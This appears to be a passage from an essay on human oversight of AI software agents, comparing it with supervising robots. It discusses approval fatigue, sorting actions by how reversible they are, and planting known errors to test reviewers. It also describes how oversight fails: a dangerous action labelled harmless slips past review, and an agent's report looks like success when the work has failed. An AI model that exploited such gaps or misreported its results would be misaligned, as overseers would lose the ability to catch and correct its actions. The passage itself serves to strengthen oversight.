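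Approval also has limits when there are many actions. NASA's software for the space station's procedures could pause for consent at any of 16 steps. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions in an hour and its user needs 15 seconds to check each one. The checks would take 100 minutes. The user will probably start approving actions without reading them, and Green's objection then applies in full. If only ten of the actions are hard to reverse, the user could check just those for two minutes each and finish in 20 minutes. But the software would have to sort the actions correctly, because the user would not see a dangerous action that was labeled harmless.

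An agent's failures can also be harder to notice than a robot's. An operator can often see or hear that a robot is stuck, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may go on producing tidy files, and its final report may look like success. It won't ask for help, just as the robots at Carnegie Mellon didn't when they mistook a jammed beam for a docked one.

In some ways, software is easier to oversee than a robot. It can keep a complete record of its actions, which the rescuers at the World Trade Center never had, and a user can often restore an earlier version of a file. Partial takeover is also simple in principle, since a person can edit one document while the agent works on another. But if both change the same document, the agent may keep working from an outdated version, much as 3T might have done if someone had turned a valve by hand without updating the system.

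An organisation could check its own oversight arrangements with the kind of count that Verhagen and colleagues suggest for firefighting robots. It could plant known errors in a copy of an agent's work, some flagged by the agent and some not, and record how many of the unflagged ones the reviewer catches. The test should use the reviewer's normal workload, because someone with one agent and plenty of time may catch errors that they would miss with ten agents and a deadline.
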